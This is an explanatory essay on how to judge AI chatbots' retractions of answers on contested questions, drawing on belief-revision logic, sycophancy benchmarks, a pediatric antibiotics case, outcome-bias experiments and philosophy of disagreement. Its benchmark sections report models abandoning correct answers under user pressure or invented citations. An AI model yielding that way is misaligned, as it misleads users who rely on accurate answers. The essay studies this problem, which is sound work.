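# Judging whether an AI was right to take back an answer when experts still disagree

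## Taking back an answer, and how tests score it when the truth is known

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often take back an answer they have just given. This can happen because the user objects, a search turns up a new document, or the model rechecks its work and finds a mistake. Some of these changes correct an error, while others replace a good answer with a bad one because the user was insistent. Researchers tell the two apart by comparing the old and new answers with one they already know to be correct.

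Many of the questions people ask have no agreed answer yet. A question is contested if qualified experts are divided on it, as they might be over whether a treatment works, or if their majority view is changing. When a model changes its answer to a contested question, there is no answer key (the set of verdicts a test uses to mark answers right or wrong) that all the experts would accept. The change may still be warranted, meaning that the evidence and arguments available to the model at that moment supported it, but the standard tests do not measure whether it was.

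### What counts as taking an answer back

Suppose a parent asks whether a daily low dose of antibiotics will keep a child's urinary infections from coming back, and a model answers that the drugs help. If the model later writes that it should not have said so and does not know, that is a retraction, the withdrawal of an earlier statement with or without a replacement. If it writes instead that the drugs do not help, the retraction is also a correction, which here means only that a different answer replaces the old one, not that the new answer is right. A partial retraction keeps the answer but states it with less confidence or narrower scope, such as by saying that the drugs probably help a little, or that they help children at high risk. Any of these is a concession if the model makes it in response to someone's objection.

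Researchers use "retraction" in different ways. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) reserve the term for a model's immediate and spontaneous acknowledgement that its answer was wrong, which excludes changes that a user asks for. They do agree that the model need not then give the right answer.

The difference between dropping a claim and accepting its opposite has an exact treatment in logic. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, represented what an agent believes as a set of sentences K that already contains everything that follows from it. Their model, which goes by the initials AGM, allows three operations:

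- Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p with its consequences and removes nothing.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and adds nothing.
- Revision, K * p, adds p and removes whatever would contradict it.

A retraction is a contraction, and a correction is a revision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006, revised 2026) gives the Levi identity as the standard way to construct a revision from a contraction: K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p, where ¬p is the negation of p. If h is "the antibiotics help", an agent that moves from h to "they do not help" first contracts by h and then adds ¬h. A bare retraction stops after the first step, when the agent holds neither h nor ¬h.

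Giving up an answer and adopting the opposite one each need their own support. An objection that discredits the only trial behind an answer is a good reason to give the answer up, but it may be no reason to believe the opposite. This must be common on contested questions, since the evidence is often strong enough to cast doubt on a claim but too weak to refute it. A test that marks every answer "right" or "wrong" has no natural place for an AI that gives up its answer without adopting the opposite.

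Taking back one sentence usually means taking back others too. *Belief Revision* (Gärdenfors, 1992) gives the example of a database containing four sentences: European swans are white, a trapped bird is a swan, it comes from Sweden, and Sweden is in Europe. The bird then turns out to be black. One of the four sentences must be given up, and logic alone does not determine which. In AGM, the agent gives up the least "entrenched" sentences, those that matter least to its other reasoning, and keeps as much of the rest as it can.

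Researchers disagree about how much an agent should regain if the objection that made it give up a belief later collapses. Under a postulate called Recovery, an agent that removes a sentence and then adds it again regains everything it had before. Suppose a model believed that antibiotics cut infections by a third, gave up the belief that they help when it learned its source was unreliable, and then learned from a better source that they do help somewhat. Under Recovery, it would again believe the figure of a third, which nothing now supports. The encyclopedia's entry gives counterexamples like this and describes Recovery as the most debated postulate in the field.

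The basic AGM model has two limitations for judging retractions. First, it treats a sentence as either accepted or not. It can therefore represent narrowing a claim's scope (Gärdenfors considers falling back to "all European swans except the one caught in the trap are white"), but not lowering confidence in it from 90% to 60%, which requires probabilities. Second, it describes how to change beliefs but not how to decide whether to change them. Its Success postulate requires that the new sentence always end up among the agent's beliefs, so a chatbot built that way would accept whatever its user asserted last. The encyclopedia's entry calls Success the most controversial of the revision postulates, and logicians have since developed variants in which the agent may refuse an input.

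### Challenging the model

Most tests of concession work the same way. The tester asks a question with a known answer, records the reply, pushes back, and records the second reply. A change from right to wrong counts as harmful, and a change from wrong to right counts as an improvement.

Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, ran this test on three models that are now old: ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They took 500 algebra problems and 500 medical questions, each with a stored true answer, and had a version of GPT-4o judge whether each reply matched it. They then challenged each model with an argument for a wrong answer if its reply had been judged correct, or for the right answer if not. The arguments came in four strengths. The weakest only stated that the model was wrong, and the others added in turn an appeal to authority, a justification, and a citation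 with an abstract. A small model, Llama 3 8B, made up the supporting material. Half of the challenges followed the answer in the same conversation. The other half were standalone messages that anticipated the answer, so a change there is not strictly a retraction.

Of 15,345 usable responses, 58.19% showed a change. Fanous and colleagues labelled 43.52% "progressive", from wrong to right, and 14.66% "regressive", from right to wrong. Both figures are shares of all usable responses, rather than of the initially wrong or initially right answers, so they depend on how often the models were right to begin with.

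The totals also hide a large difference between the two subjects. Added together, the published counts show that about 10% of the changes in algebra went from right to wrong (531 of 5,384), compared with about 48% in medicine (1,719 of 3,545). Part of that gap may be due to the models being weaker in medicine, and part may be due to the marking. Marking was less clear-cut in medicine, where experts disagree more often, than in algebra, where it only required checking whether two expressions were equal. A medical reply could count as incorrect for being incomplete, and one physician checked only 20 of the judge's medical verdicts.

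Fanous and colleagues called every change in either direction sycophancy. That is too broad here, where the word should mean giving a person's opinion more weight than it deserves as evidence. A model that switches from a wrong answer to the right one after reading a sound argument is not being sycophantic. Their more informative finding is that simply telling the model it was wrong produced the most progressive changes and invented citations produced the most regressive ones, apparently because the models were responding to what looked like evidence.

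*TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, October 30, 2026) tested thirteen models on 200 problems in statics, the mechanics of structures at rest. Each problem is about the forces in a truss, a frame of straight bars. Two independent computer solutions had to agree on each answer to within about one part in ten thousand, and then a person checked it. The researchers first had each model solve the problems. In a separate run, they showed it a fully correct student solution and a message from the student, who was sure the work was wrong because friends, the professor and the textbook's answer key all had a different result.

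The models solved between 64.5% and 97.0% of the problems. Even on problems they had solved, they told the student that correct work was wrong in between 1.6% (Gemini 4 Argon) and 50.0% (GLM-5.3-Flash) of cases. The pooled rate was 12.4% for the ten proprietary models and 34.6% for the three open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. A model's skill at solving statics problems poorly predicted how often it confirmed correct work. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the second-most problems, at 95.5%, but confirmed only 78.0% of the correct student solutions, while Claude Fable 5.1 solved 86.0% and confirmed 92.5%.

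So giving way to a mistaken user is still a problem in late 2026, though no longer for all leading models. However, the model that rejected the student's work had not given its own answer earlier in that conversation, so the rejection was similar to a retraction but not one. Apostolakis and colleagues also did not test what happened when the student asked neutrally about correct work, so some of the rejections might have happened without any pressure. And because every objection in that run was mistaken, a model that never gave way would have scored perfectly, so the run did not measure the trade-off between firmness and openness to good objections.

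The student's message is evidence, because if a professor and an answer key really did disagree with a student's result, most people would think the student was probably wrong. In statics, a model can reasonably discount that evidence because it can calculate the forces and confirm that the solution is correct. It has no comparable calculation when the professor's view is about a disputed treatment.

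### Retraction without an objection

Yang and Jia studied models that take answers back unprompted. They collected a model's answers to questions that tend to produce errors, such as naming a politician born in New York City. They then asked the same model separate questions about each answer. If it had named Hillary Clinton, for example, they asked where she was born. They kept a wrong answer only when the model's replies to these questions contradicted it, which showed that the model had the information to spot the mistake. Then they put the answer back in the conversation as the model's own words and let the model continue writing. Another model judged whether the continuation took the answer back, and agreed with human judges on 77 of 80 examples.

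They scored the results with two ratios:

Retraction recall = wrong answers retracted ÷ all wrong answers

Retraction precision = wrong answers retracted ÷ all answers retracted

Recall is low when a model lets its errors stand, and precision is low when it takes back good answers along with bad ones. For three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, small even in 2025, recall ranged from 1.5% to 25.8% and precision from 77% to 99%. These models seldom took back an answer, but they were usually right when they did. Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which write out long reasoning and interrupt themselves far more often, so the low recall may not apply to today's systems.

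Precision depends on the mix of questions as well as on the model. If a model retracts 26 of every 100 wrong answers and 3 of every 100 right ones, its precision is 26/29, or 90%, on a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If right answers outnumber wrong ones by ten to one, the same model makes 26 good retractions for every 30 bad ones, and its precision drops to 46%.

Yang and Jia also trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to detect whether the model was treating a statement as true. This signal predicted retraction better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. They then altered the activity at the last word of the answer. Pushing it towards "false" made the models retract more than 70% of the time across the whole dataset, which included right answers, and pushing it towards "true" brought retraction close to zero. The intervention supplied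 no information about politicians or their birthplaces. Models can therefore retract an answer without a new reason, and a retraction alone is weak evidence that the model had one.

All of these measures depend on knowing which answers are correct. The count of wrong answers appears in both numerators and one denominator of Yang and Jia's ratios, and without it only the raw number of retractions is left. Apostolakis and colleagues relied on two solvers' certification to say that rejected work was correct. The SycEval experimenters had to know whether the first answer was right before they could decide which way to argue. SycEval's overall figure of 58.19% counts changes in the verdict, so it can't be calculated without verdicts.

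### The case of the antibiotics

The answer key itself can be in dispute, as it is for the question about children's urinary infections. Cochrane, an international organisation that pools the results of medical trials, has published four versions of one review on whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat infections. In the first, from 2001, the reviewers found three small trials comparing the drugs with placebo or no treatment, judged most of the published research poorly designed, and called for large, properly randomised trials. They repeated the call in 2006, when they had five trials against placebo or no treatment, with 406 children. In 2011 they concluded that the drugs "appear to reduce" repeat infections, with a small benefit to weigh against the growth of resistant bacteria. In the most recent version, *Long-term antibiotics for preventing recurrent urinary tract infection in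 children* (2019), Williams and Craig wrote that the drugs "may reduce" repeat infections and that the benefit may be small.

The verdict that there was too little evidence therefore dates from 2006 and earlier, although the dataset that made the case familiar in AI research, described in *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025), dates it to 2011. The central estimate hardly changed between 2011 and 2019. The better-conducted trials gave a risk ratio of 0.68 both times, meaning about a third fewer infections among treated children, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.48 to 0.95. Pooling all the trials gave 0.75 both times, with an interval that included both no effect and harm.

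Other experts read the evidence differently. In its 2011 guideline *Urinary tract infection*, the American Academy of Pediatrics held that the six most recent studies did not support preventive antibiotics for infants aged 2 to 24 months, unless they had the most severe grade of reflux, a condition in which urine flows back towards the kidneys. The Academy promised to consider the results of RIVUR, a large trial then under way, which reported in 2014 on 607 children with reflux. *Antimicrobial prophylaxis for vesicoureteral reflux* recounts that infections recurred in 12.9% of the children on antibiotics and 23.6% of those on placebo, yet routine use stayed controversial because doctors would have to treat about ten children to prevent a recurrence in one. In *Management of Pediatric Urinary Tract Infections*, an expert panel still agreed in 2022 that long-term antibiotics seem to have no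 effect on the risk of recurrence.

Suppose a model in 2013 had read everything published up to then. It tells a parent that the antibiotics help. The parent objects, citing the Academy's guideline, and the model withdraws the claim and writes that nobody knows. Under the usual scoring, the label for this concession depends on whose verdict is used as the correct answer.

| Answer key | Verdict | Label for withdrawing "they help" |
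|---|---|---|
| Cochrane, 2006 | Better trials needed | Wrong to right |
| Cochrane, 2011 | Appear to help, small benefit | Right to wrong |
| American Academy of Pediatrics, 2011 | Not supported for most infants | Wrong to right |
| Cochrane, 2019 | May help, benefit may be small | Right to wrong |
| Expert panel, 2022 | Seem to have no effect | Wrong to right |

The Academy and the Cochrane reviewers disagree partly because they considered different groups. The Academy was writing about infants, most of them with mild reflux or none, and the reviewers about children in general. A partial retraction might have served the parent better than keeping the answer or withdrawing it entirely. It could have said that the drugs probably prevent some infections, that the benefit is small, and that the Academy advises against relying on them for a child under two without severe reflux. The table has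 no label for a partial retraction.

### Weighing an objection and scoring a probability

Two pieces of arithmetic make room for it. One is Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

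The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the model in 2013 gave "they help" a probability of 70%, which is odds of 7 to 3, and had missed the Academy's guideline. Suppose also that experts would publish such a guideline with probability 0.3 if the drugs helped and 0.6 if they did not (both numbers are invented). The likelihood ratio is then 0.5, the new odds are 7 to 6, and the probability falls to about 54%, which warrants a partial retraction. To justify dropping to 20%, the guideline would have to be more than nine times as likely if the drugs did not help as if they did.

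A parent who only says "I don't think that's right" may supply no evidence. If parents say this equally often about true and false answers, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 70%. It should also stay there if the parent repeats an objection or cites a guideline that the model already took into account in arriving at 70%. In these terms, sycophancy is treating an opinion as though its likelihood ratio were further from 1 than it is.

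The other tool is the Brier score, which grades a stated probability. It is the squared difference between the probability p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A 70% probability that the drugs help scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if they do and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if they do not.

Squaring the difference gives a model its best (lowest) expected score when it states its true probability. If that probability is q, the expected score for stating p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. With q at 0.7, the expected score is 0.21 for stating 0.7, 0.25 for stating 0.5, and 0.30 for stating 1. A scoring method that rewards stating the true probability in this way is called a proper scoring rule. The unsquared difference is not a proper scoring rule. With it, the same model's expected score would be 0.42 for stating 0.7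 and only 0.30 for stating 1, so the model would do better to exaggerate.

This scoring method doesn't require the 2013 retraction, from 70% to 54%, to be either right or wrong, but it does require an outcome. If the grader (the person, panel or model doing the scoring) relies on the 2019 Cochrane review and enters a 1, the retraction worsens the model's score from 0.09 to 0.21. If the grader follows the 2022 panel and enters a 0, the retraction improves the score from 0.49 to 0.29.

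## Judging a retraction by the evidence at the time or by how the question turned out

The model in 2013 had to decide whether to lower its confidence based on the published trials, the Academy's guideline and the parent's objection. The 1 or 0 that a later grader would enter for the antibiotics was not available. An evaluator can judge the decision by whether the evidence at the time supported it, or wait to see whether it brought the model closer to the truth. The two methods mostly agree on easy questions but can give opposite marks to the same retraction when the question is contested.

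### The argument for judging by the evidence

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue for judging by the evidence. They study how models revise their answers when new information arrives during a conversation, and they hold that evaluators should judge a revision "ex ante", meaning by the support available when the model made it. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

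1. In deciding whether to change an answer, a model can use only the information it has at that moment.
2. That information does not include whether the answer is true. Credible evidence can favour a false answer, and an unsupported assertion can happen to be true.
3. It is a mistake to hold a model accountable for information it could not have used.
4. So whether a change is warranted depends on the support available at the time, and not on whether the new answer turns out to be true.

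Premise 1 is hard to deny, but it doesn't specify what evidence a model "has". Suppose the model in 2013 could have searched the web but didn't, and missed a guideline it would have found in seconds. If evaluators count only what was in the conversation, they will excuse a bad answer from a model that never looks anything up. If they count everything it could have found, they need to decide how long it should have searched. A test can avoid this problem by giving every model the same documents.

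Premise 2 holds for contested questions but is weaker for problems like the trusses, where the model can work out the true answer. A model that abandons a correct solution to such a problem also goes against evidence available to it, so a statics test can grade retractions against the true answer without much unfairness.

Premise 3 is a value judgement, and people do sometimes hold others responsible for results. The psychologists Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, accept that harsher punishment for worse results can make sense, because a judge seldom knows what the person knew and the damage is a clue to how careless they were. But they distinguish punishing a person from judging the quality of the decision. Advice to someone making a decision cannot include information that arrives only afterwards. Similarly, a developer can tell a model to retract its false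 claims, but the model can only follow that instruction by weighing its evidence about which claims are false.

If the premises hold, they establish which facts bear on whether a retraction is warranted, but not how much support it needs. For example, they don't settle whether the model should still tell the parent, at 54%, that the drugs help. Shapira and colleagues leave this open. They think the weight a model should give to signals such as a user's confidence or claimed expertise depends on the stakes and on the role people want the system to play.

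### Four cases

Suppose a model tells a parent that the antibiotics help and gives a probability of 70%, which the evidence supports. The parent, who has no special knowledge, either says only "I don't think that's right" or reports a new, very large and apparently well-run trial that found no benefit. Suppose also that further research settles the question years later. The table shows the four combinations in which the evidence at the time and the eventual outcome lead to opposite verdicts.

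| Case | Objection | Model's response | Later finding | Judged by evidence | Judged by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky concession | Bare assertion | Withdraws the claim | Drugs do not help | Unwarranted | Good |
| Unlucky concession | Strong new trial | Withdraws the claim | Drugs help | Warranted | Bad |
| Justified firmness | Bare assertion | Keeps the claim | Drugs do not help | Warranted | Bad |
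| Lucky stubbornness | Strong new trial | Keeps the claim | Drugs help | Unwarranted | Good |

In the lucky concession, the model dropped a false claim because a parent sounded doubtful. It would have dropped a true claim just as readily, so the good result is no reason to trust its next retraction.

The concession would be unlucky if the new trial's pharmacy had mixed up the pills and nobody discovered this for years. The model would still have done what a careful doctor would have done with the same report. Marking it down for conceding would teach it to discount large trials.

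The model was justified in standing firm, although this looks bad afterwards because the claim it kept was false. It had put the probability that the drugs helped at 70%, which left a 30% chance that they did not, and the parent gave it no reason to change that estimate.

The model that kept its answer turned out to be right, but it did not account for the best evidence it had. Keeping the answer would have been justified if the model had identified something odd about the pills in the trial report. An evaluator therefore has to look at the model's reasons as well as its replies.

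These mismatches can be common. In the earlier example with invented numbers, experts would publish a critical guideline with probability 0.3 if the drugs helped and 0.6 if they did not. If a model starts with a 70% probability that the drugs help and follows Bayes' rule, that probability falls to 54% if the guideline appears. It rises to 80% if none appears, because the absence of criticism is slight evidence that they help. Both changes are as large as the evidence justifies. But the change worsens the model's Brier score if the drugs help and the guideline appears, which has a 21% chance, or if they do not help and no guideline appears, which has a 12% chance. A grader who judged each change by its result would therefore mark down about a third of the changes made by a model that weighed the evidence correctly.

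### How knowing the result affects the grade

Baron and Hershey tested whether people can ignore the outcome when they judge someone else's decision. In five experiments, they told participants everything relevant that the decision maker had known, and then told them how the decision had turned out. Any effect of the outcome on participants' ratings was therefore a bias.

In the first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical cases from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). One case was about a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students gave his physician's decision to operate an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, the average gap was 0.70. Students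 rated the successful case higher in 44% of pairs, the failed case higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest. When Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether results ought to count, seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias.

The third experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel because participants might have suspected that a physician knew more than the description mentioned. Forty people rated the choices from −30 to 30. When a man gave up a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300, his choice averaged 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, his choice averaged 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Graders could likewise mark a model down for keeping its answer because the one it declined to adopt later proved right.

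The fifth experiment most resembles judging a retraction, because the person in it changed course. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that another student was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, and that each would win $20 if the card drawn was red. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and the other, the "mystery deck", had an unknown mix. In half of the versions, the other student drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested that the mystery deck was short of red cards, but not after a red one.

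Baron and Hershey then measured whether participants had become more willing to let this student choose for them. When the student had drawn red, switched for no good reason and won again, 13 of 29 participants became more willing and 1 became less willing. When the student had drawn black, switched for a good reason and lost again, 3 of 29 became more willing and 12 became less willing. Only a few participants mentioned that the first card was informative. Most may have missed the reason for switching and relied on the result because it was easier to see.

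The first experiment was small, but a much larger one found the same effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the bypass case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one outcome. They rated the decision 1.78 on average when the patient lived and 0.68 when he died. Unlike the Pennsylvania students, most of these participants thought that outcomes should count, with average answers above 4 on a five-point scale. For them, using the outcome was a considered view and perhaps not a mistake. But the 44 people who said that outcomes should not count also gave higher ratings after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96).

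Neither study was about AI, and the size of the effect could differ for retractions. In the larger study, people rated the decision lower when they knew the patient had died, but their ratings stayed on the "correct" side of the scale. This suggests that knowing the outcome might distort judgments of a retraction in the same way.

Graders of old retractions would also be prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable a known result was. Baron and Hershey, who credit its discovery to Baruch Fischhoff in 1975, stated the probabilities in their own cases to prevent it. Nobody can state the probabilities for the antibiotics in 2013 that precisely. Since Baron and Hershey concluded that knowing about outcome bias is not enough to remove it, it is safer to have graders judge a retraction before they learn how the question turned out.

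### What can be said for outcomes

A parent deciding whether to give a child antibiotics needs a true answer, and a well-reasoned mistake could do harm. This is a good reason to track whether a model's answers are true. It is a weaker reason to use truth as the test of whether an answer was warranted, because the parent also has to decide now, without knowing how the question will turn out. Of the answers available today, the best-supported one is the most likely to be true. In the guideline example, following the evidence improves the expected Brier score from 0.210 to 0.193, even though it makes the actual score worse a third of the time.

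Outcomes are also more informative when there are many of them. Luck tends to even out, so a model whose retractions bring it closer to the truth over hundreds of independent questions is probably good at weighing evidence. Baron and Hershey regard outcomes as legitimate evidence when the judge does not know what the decision maker knew, and when someone can learn about the probabilities from a run of similar decisions.

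Judging retractions by outcomes is difficult because it takes many questions. In the guideline example, the average improvement is 0.017 per question, while the change on a single question typically varies by about 0.12. It would take around 200 settled, independent questions for the average improvement to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real effect from chance. Contested questions are seldom independent. If twenty of them depend on the same disputed way of running trials, one discovery about that method could settle them all, and they would count for little more than one question. Even a good average reflects only the model's general method, so the evaluator can't tell from it whether a particular retraction was warranted.

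The hardest problem with judging a retraction by the evidence is that someone has to weigh that evidence. A grader who is convinced that the antibiotics work may find the Academy's guideline unpersuasive and call the 2013 retraction unwarranted, while a grader who doubts the drugs may call it overdue. The grader's opinion on the disputed question would then still decide the mark. Shapira and colleagues partly concede this. They treat Bayes' rule as the ideal standard for whether a change is warranted, but note that its inputs, the model's initial confidence and how informative the source is, are usually unknown in ordinary conversation.

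Bayes' rule helps separate disagreement about whether an answer is right from disagreement about how far new evidence should change a model's confidence in it. Before the guideline appeared, one grader might have given the drugs an 80% chance of helping, and another 30%. If both think the guideline was half as likely to appear if the drugs helped as if they didn't, both should halve their odds, moving to 67% and 18%. They still disagree about the drugs, but they can agree that a model that started at 70% should have ended near 54%, and that staying at 70% or falling to 10% would have been a mistake. Graders should find it easiest to agree about bare assertions and repeated objections, which add little or no evidence whichever side is right.

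That is only a partial reply, because experts often disagree about the strength of evidence too. The Academy and the Cochrane reviewers differed partly over which children the trials were informative about. However, judging by outcome also involves opinion. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) gives the example of multiple myeloma, a cancer diagnosed partly from the percentage of plasma cells in a patient's bone marrow. Experienced specialists disagree about which borderline cells to count. If a dataset records only the majority's label, it hides the disagreement, and a model's "accuracy" is its agreement with that majority. Similarly, the outcome of a contested question is often a judgment that experts reached later by weighing evidence.

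### Whether a speaker must take back a false claim

Philosophers have asked when speakers in ordinary conversation have a duty to retract a claim. John MacFarlane argues that they must do so if the claim is untrue as assessed now, even if it was proper to make it at the time.

In *The truth about assertion and retraction*, a review of experiments on the subject, Kneer and Marsili explain the view with one of MacFarlane's examples. As a child, MacFarlane told his mother that fish sticks were tasty. As an adult he no longer likes them, and would take the claim back if someone reminded him of it. On his theory, the truth of "fish sticks are tasty" depends on the tastes of the person assessing it, so the claim was true by the child's tastes and is false by the adult's. Similarly, he holds that the truth of claims about what "might" be the case depends on the assessor's information.

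For a plain factual claim, such as that antibiotics reduce infections, MacFarlane's rule requires retracting the claim if it is false. The rule is more controversial for hedged claims. Suppose a model had said in 2013 that the drugs might halve the number of infections, and later trials ruled this out. The rule would require the model to retract the claim, even though it fitted everything known in 2013.

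MacFarlane does not regard a retraction as an admission of fault, so his rule allows that the original answer was warranted. The rule is less useful for deciding whether the retraction was warranted. If a claim is false, a model complies with the rule by taking the claim back without good reason, and breaks it by keeping the claim on good evidence. Since a model can check truth only through its evidence, it can only try to follow the rule by doing what the evidence supports.

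Experiments have also cast doubt on whether people accept such a duty. Knobe and Yalcin (2014), in *Epistemic modals and context*, gave 130 people a story about Fat Tony, a mobster who fakes his own death. On television, one expert says Fat Tony is dead and another says he might be. The readers knew he was alive, but they were still more inclined to call the second expert's statement true than false. If people judged claims about what might be true by their own information, these readers should have called both statements false.

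Knobe and Yalcin also asked about retraction, using a story in which Sally says that Joe might be in Boston and then learns that he is in Berkeley. Participants agreed that it would be "appropriate" for her to take back what she said, which seemed to favour MacFarlane. But according to Kneer and Marsili's review, when Kneer repeated the experiment and asked whether she was "required" to take it back, participants did not think so. Marques (2024), in *Falsity and Retraction*, likewise found that speakers of American English and of Spanish in Spain did not consider a retraction required. Kneer also tested the fish sticks example, and participants disagreed both that the childhood claim had been false and that the speaker had to take it back.

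Some evidence points the other way. Kneer and Marsili mention a 2023 study by Almagro and colleagues about a speaker who calls a basketball player lousy before the player wins a major award. Participants somewhat agreed that the speaker needed to retract the remark, especially if it had been public. Kneer and Marsili suggest that participants may have been reacting to the unfairness of publicly disparaging a good player.

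Marques has challenged the rule on philosophical grounds too. Adapting an objection by Gareth Evans, published posthumously in 1985, Marques argues that people who assert something need not commit themselves to retracting it later and admitting that it was incorrect. MacFarlane's point that retraction is not an admission of fault answers part of this, but it does not explain why a speaker would take on the duty. The dispute matters for MacFarlane's wider theory because, according to *Retractions* (2018), mandatory retraction is crucial to the argument that truth can depend on who is assessing a claim.

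Kneer and Marsili propose instead that truth is the aim of an assertion but not a condition for being allowed to make it. They compare a false assertion to a missed penalty kick in football, which fails even though the player has broken no rule. In one of Kneer's experiments, a woman says there is yoghurt in her fridge. Participants judged whether she should say so by whether she had good reason to believe it, not by whether it was true. If a false but well-supported claim breaks no rule, taking it back later can be appropriate without being required.

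These experiments are about what people expect of each other, and developers could reasonably ask more of a model. *Nevermind*, a chapter on retraction as a speech act, describes it as the cooperative response to having said something untrue, but one that requires effort and loses the speaker face. This may partly explain why people don't insist on retractions, but it is a weaker excuse for a model whose user is about to act on a medical claim.

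### Three separate verdicts

The distinction between a permissible claim and a successful one suggests that a retraction should not receive a single mark. An evaluator has three questions to answer:

- Was the first answer warranted by what the model had when it gave it?
- Was the retraction warranted by what the model had when it made it?
- Is the final answer true?

Any combination of answers is possible. Suppose a model tells the parent that the antibiotics help and bases this on a trial that does not exist. The parent only asks, "Are you sure?" The model looks for the trial, cannot find it, and withdraws the claim. The first answer was unwarranted, even if the drugs do help, but the retraction was warranted. The parent offered no evidence, but the model's own search showed that its claim lacked support. A grader who looked only at the parent's message would confuse this with the lucky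 concession, in which the model gave way without checking.

If a model only retracts its claim about the drugs and says it does not know, it leaves no final answer to judge true or false. An evaluator can still ask whether the evidence justified giving up the claim, and whether the model had enough evidence to say something more useful.

Graders could find both the model's first answer and its partial retraction in 2013, from 70% to 54% confidence, warranted. The 2011 Cochrane review gave the model some support for its first answer, and the Academy's guideline was a reason to lower its confidence. Graders could have recorded both verdicts the same day, before any later result could influence them. They would have had to leave open whether the drugs help, which experts still dispute.

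## When expert disagreement is itself a reason to back down

The Academy's guideline explained how the Academy had read the studies, which gave the model in 2013 something to weigh. A parent might report only that children's doctors disagree about the antibiotics. If the model has already read every trial, that report adds no facts about the drugs, but it may still be a reason to lower its confidence, since competent people have read the same trials and reached a different answer.

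Philosophers call this problem "peer disagreement". In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) counts someone as your peer on a question if you think the two of you are equally likely to be mistaken when you disagree about it.

### The equal-weight view

The standard example comes from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Five friends finish dinner and agree to add a 20% tip and split the bill evenly. Two of them work out the shares in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45, and they are equally confident. When they have disagreed at past dinners, each has been right equally often, and neither is unusually tired or has drunk more wine tonight. Christensen thinks each should now give the two answers roughly equal credence. Although neither has offered an argument, each friend's answer is evidence that the other made an arithmetic mistake.

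The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) breaks this equal-weight view into three premises:

1. Defeat: learning that a peer disagrees with you is a reason to think you are mistaken.
2. Equal weight: that reason is as strong as the reason your own opinion gives you to think you are right.
3. Independence: any reason for discounting the peer's opinion must be independent of the disagreement itself.

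If all three hold, and you have no independent reason to discount your peer's opinion, you should both move to the midpoint between your views. If you are 70% confident and your peer is 30% confident, you should both move to 50%.

The case for backing down depends mostly on Independence. Christensen's later paper *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* explains that this principle is meant to stop people from arguing "the claim is true, she denies it, so she is wrong and I can ignore her". With that argument, a beginner could dismiss any number of experts. Under Independence, a model can still discount a specialist who gave an opinion before an important trial reported, but it can't discount the specialist just because its own reading of the trials favours the drugs.

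Elga defends the view by considering what would follow if it were false. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of horse races, and whenever you disagree you are 70% confident that you are right. After a hundred disagreements, you would conclude that you had been right about seventy times and were therefore the better judge, without having checked a single result. Likewise, a model can't establish that it understands medicine better than doctors do by counting the times they disagreed with it.

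The best-known objection is that the view leads to too much doubt. Able people disagree about almost every interesting question in politics, philosophy and parts of science, so the view seems to imply that everyone should suspend judgment on all of them. A model that followed this rule would answer most contested questions by saying that nobody knows.

Elga replies that people seldom count their opponents on such questions as peers. Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and Ann also thinks Beth is wrong about many related matters, such as whether human beings have souls. So even setting aside her own reasoning about abortion, Ann doesn't expect Beth to be right about it. This reply makes the view easier to accept, but a model could use it to ignore every specialist who distrusts small trials, and those specialists could use it to ignore the model for trusting them. Christensen accepts more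 of the consequence and thinks people in fields full of disagreement should be less confident. That seems better for a model, which can lower its confidence and still answer.

Weatherson also objects that many able philosophers reject the equal-weight view itself, so its supporters seem to have a reason to doubt it.

### The total-evidence view

Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that averaging two peers' estimates ignores the evidence they started with. In one case, the evidence supports a probability of 20% for some claim. One person reads it correctly and arrives at 20%, while a peer misreads it and arrives at 80%. On the equal-weight view, both should move to 50% whatever the evidence supports. In another case, the evidence supports 30%, but two peers misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. They compare answers and settle on 80%. Kelly finds it hard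 to believe that 80% has become reasonable just because two people made similar mistakes.

Kelly instead proposes the total-evidence view, which starts from the premise that reasonable belief depends on all the evidence a person has. After a disagreement, that includes the original evidence and both opinions. The opinions are "higher-order" evidence, or evidence about what the original evidence supports. Since neither kind always outweighs the other, the person who read the original evidence correctly should move towards the peer's opinion, but may stop short of halfway.

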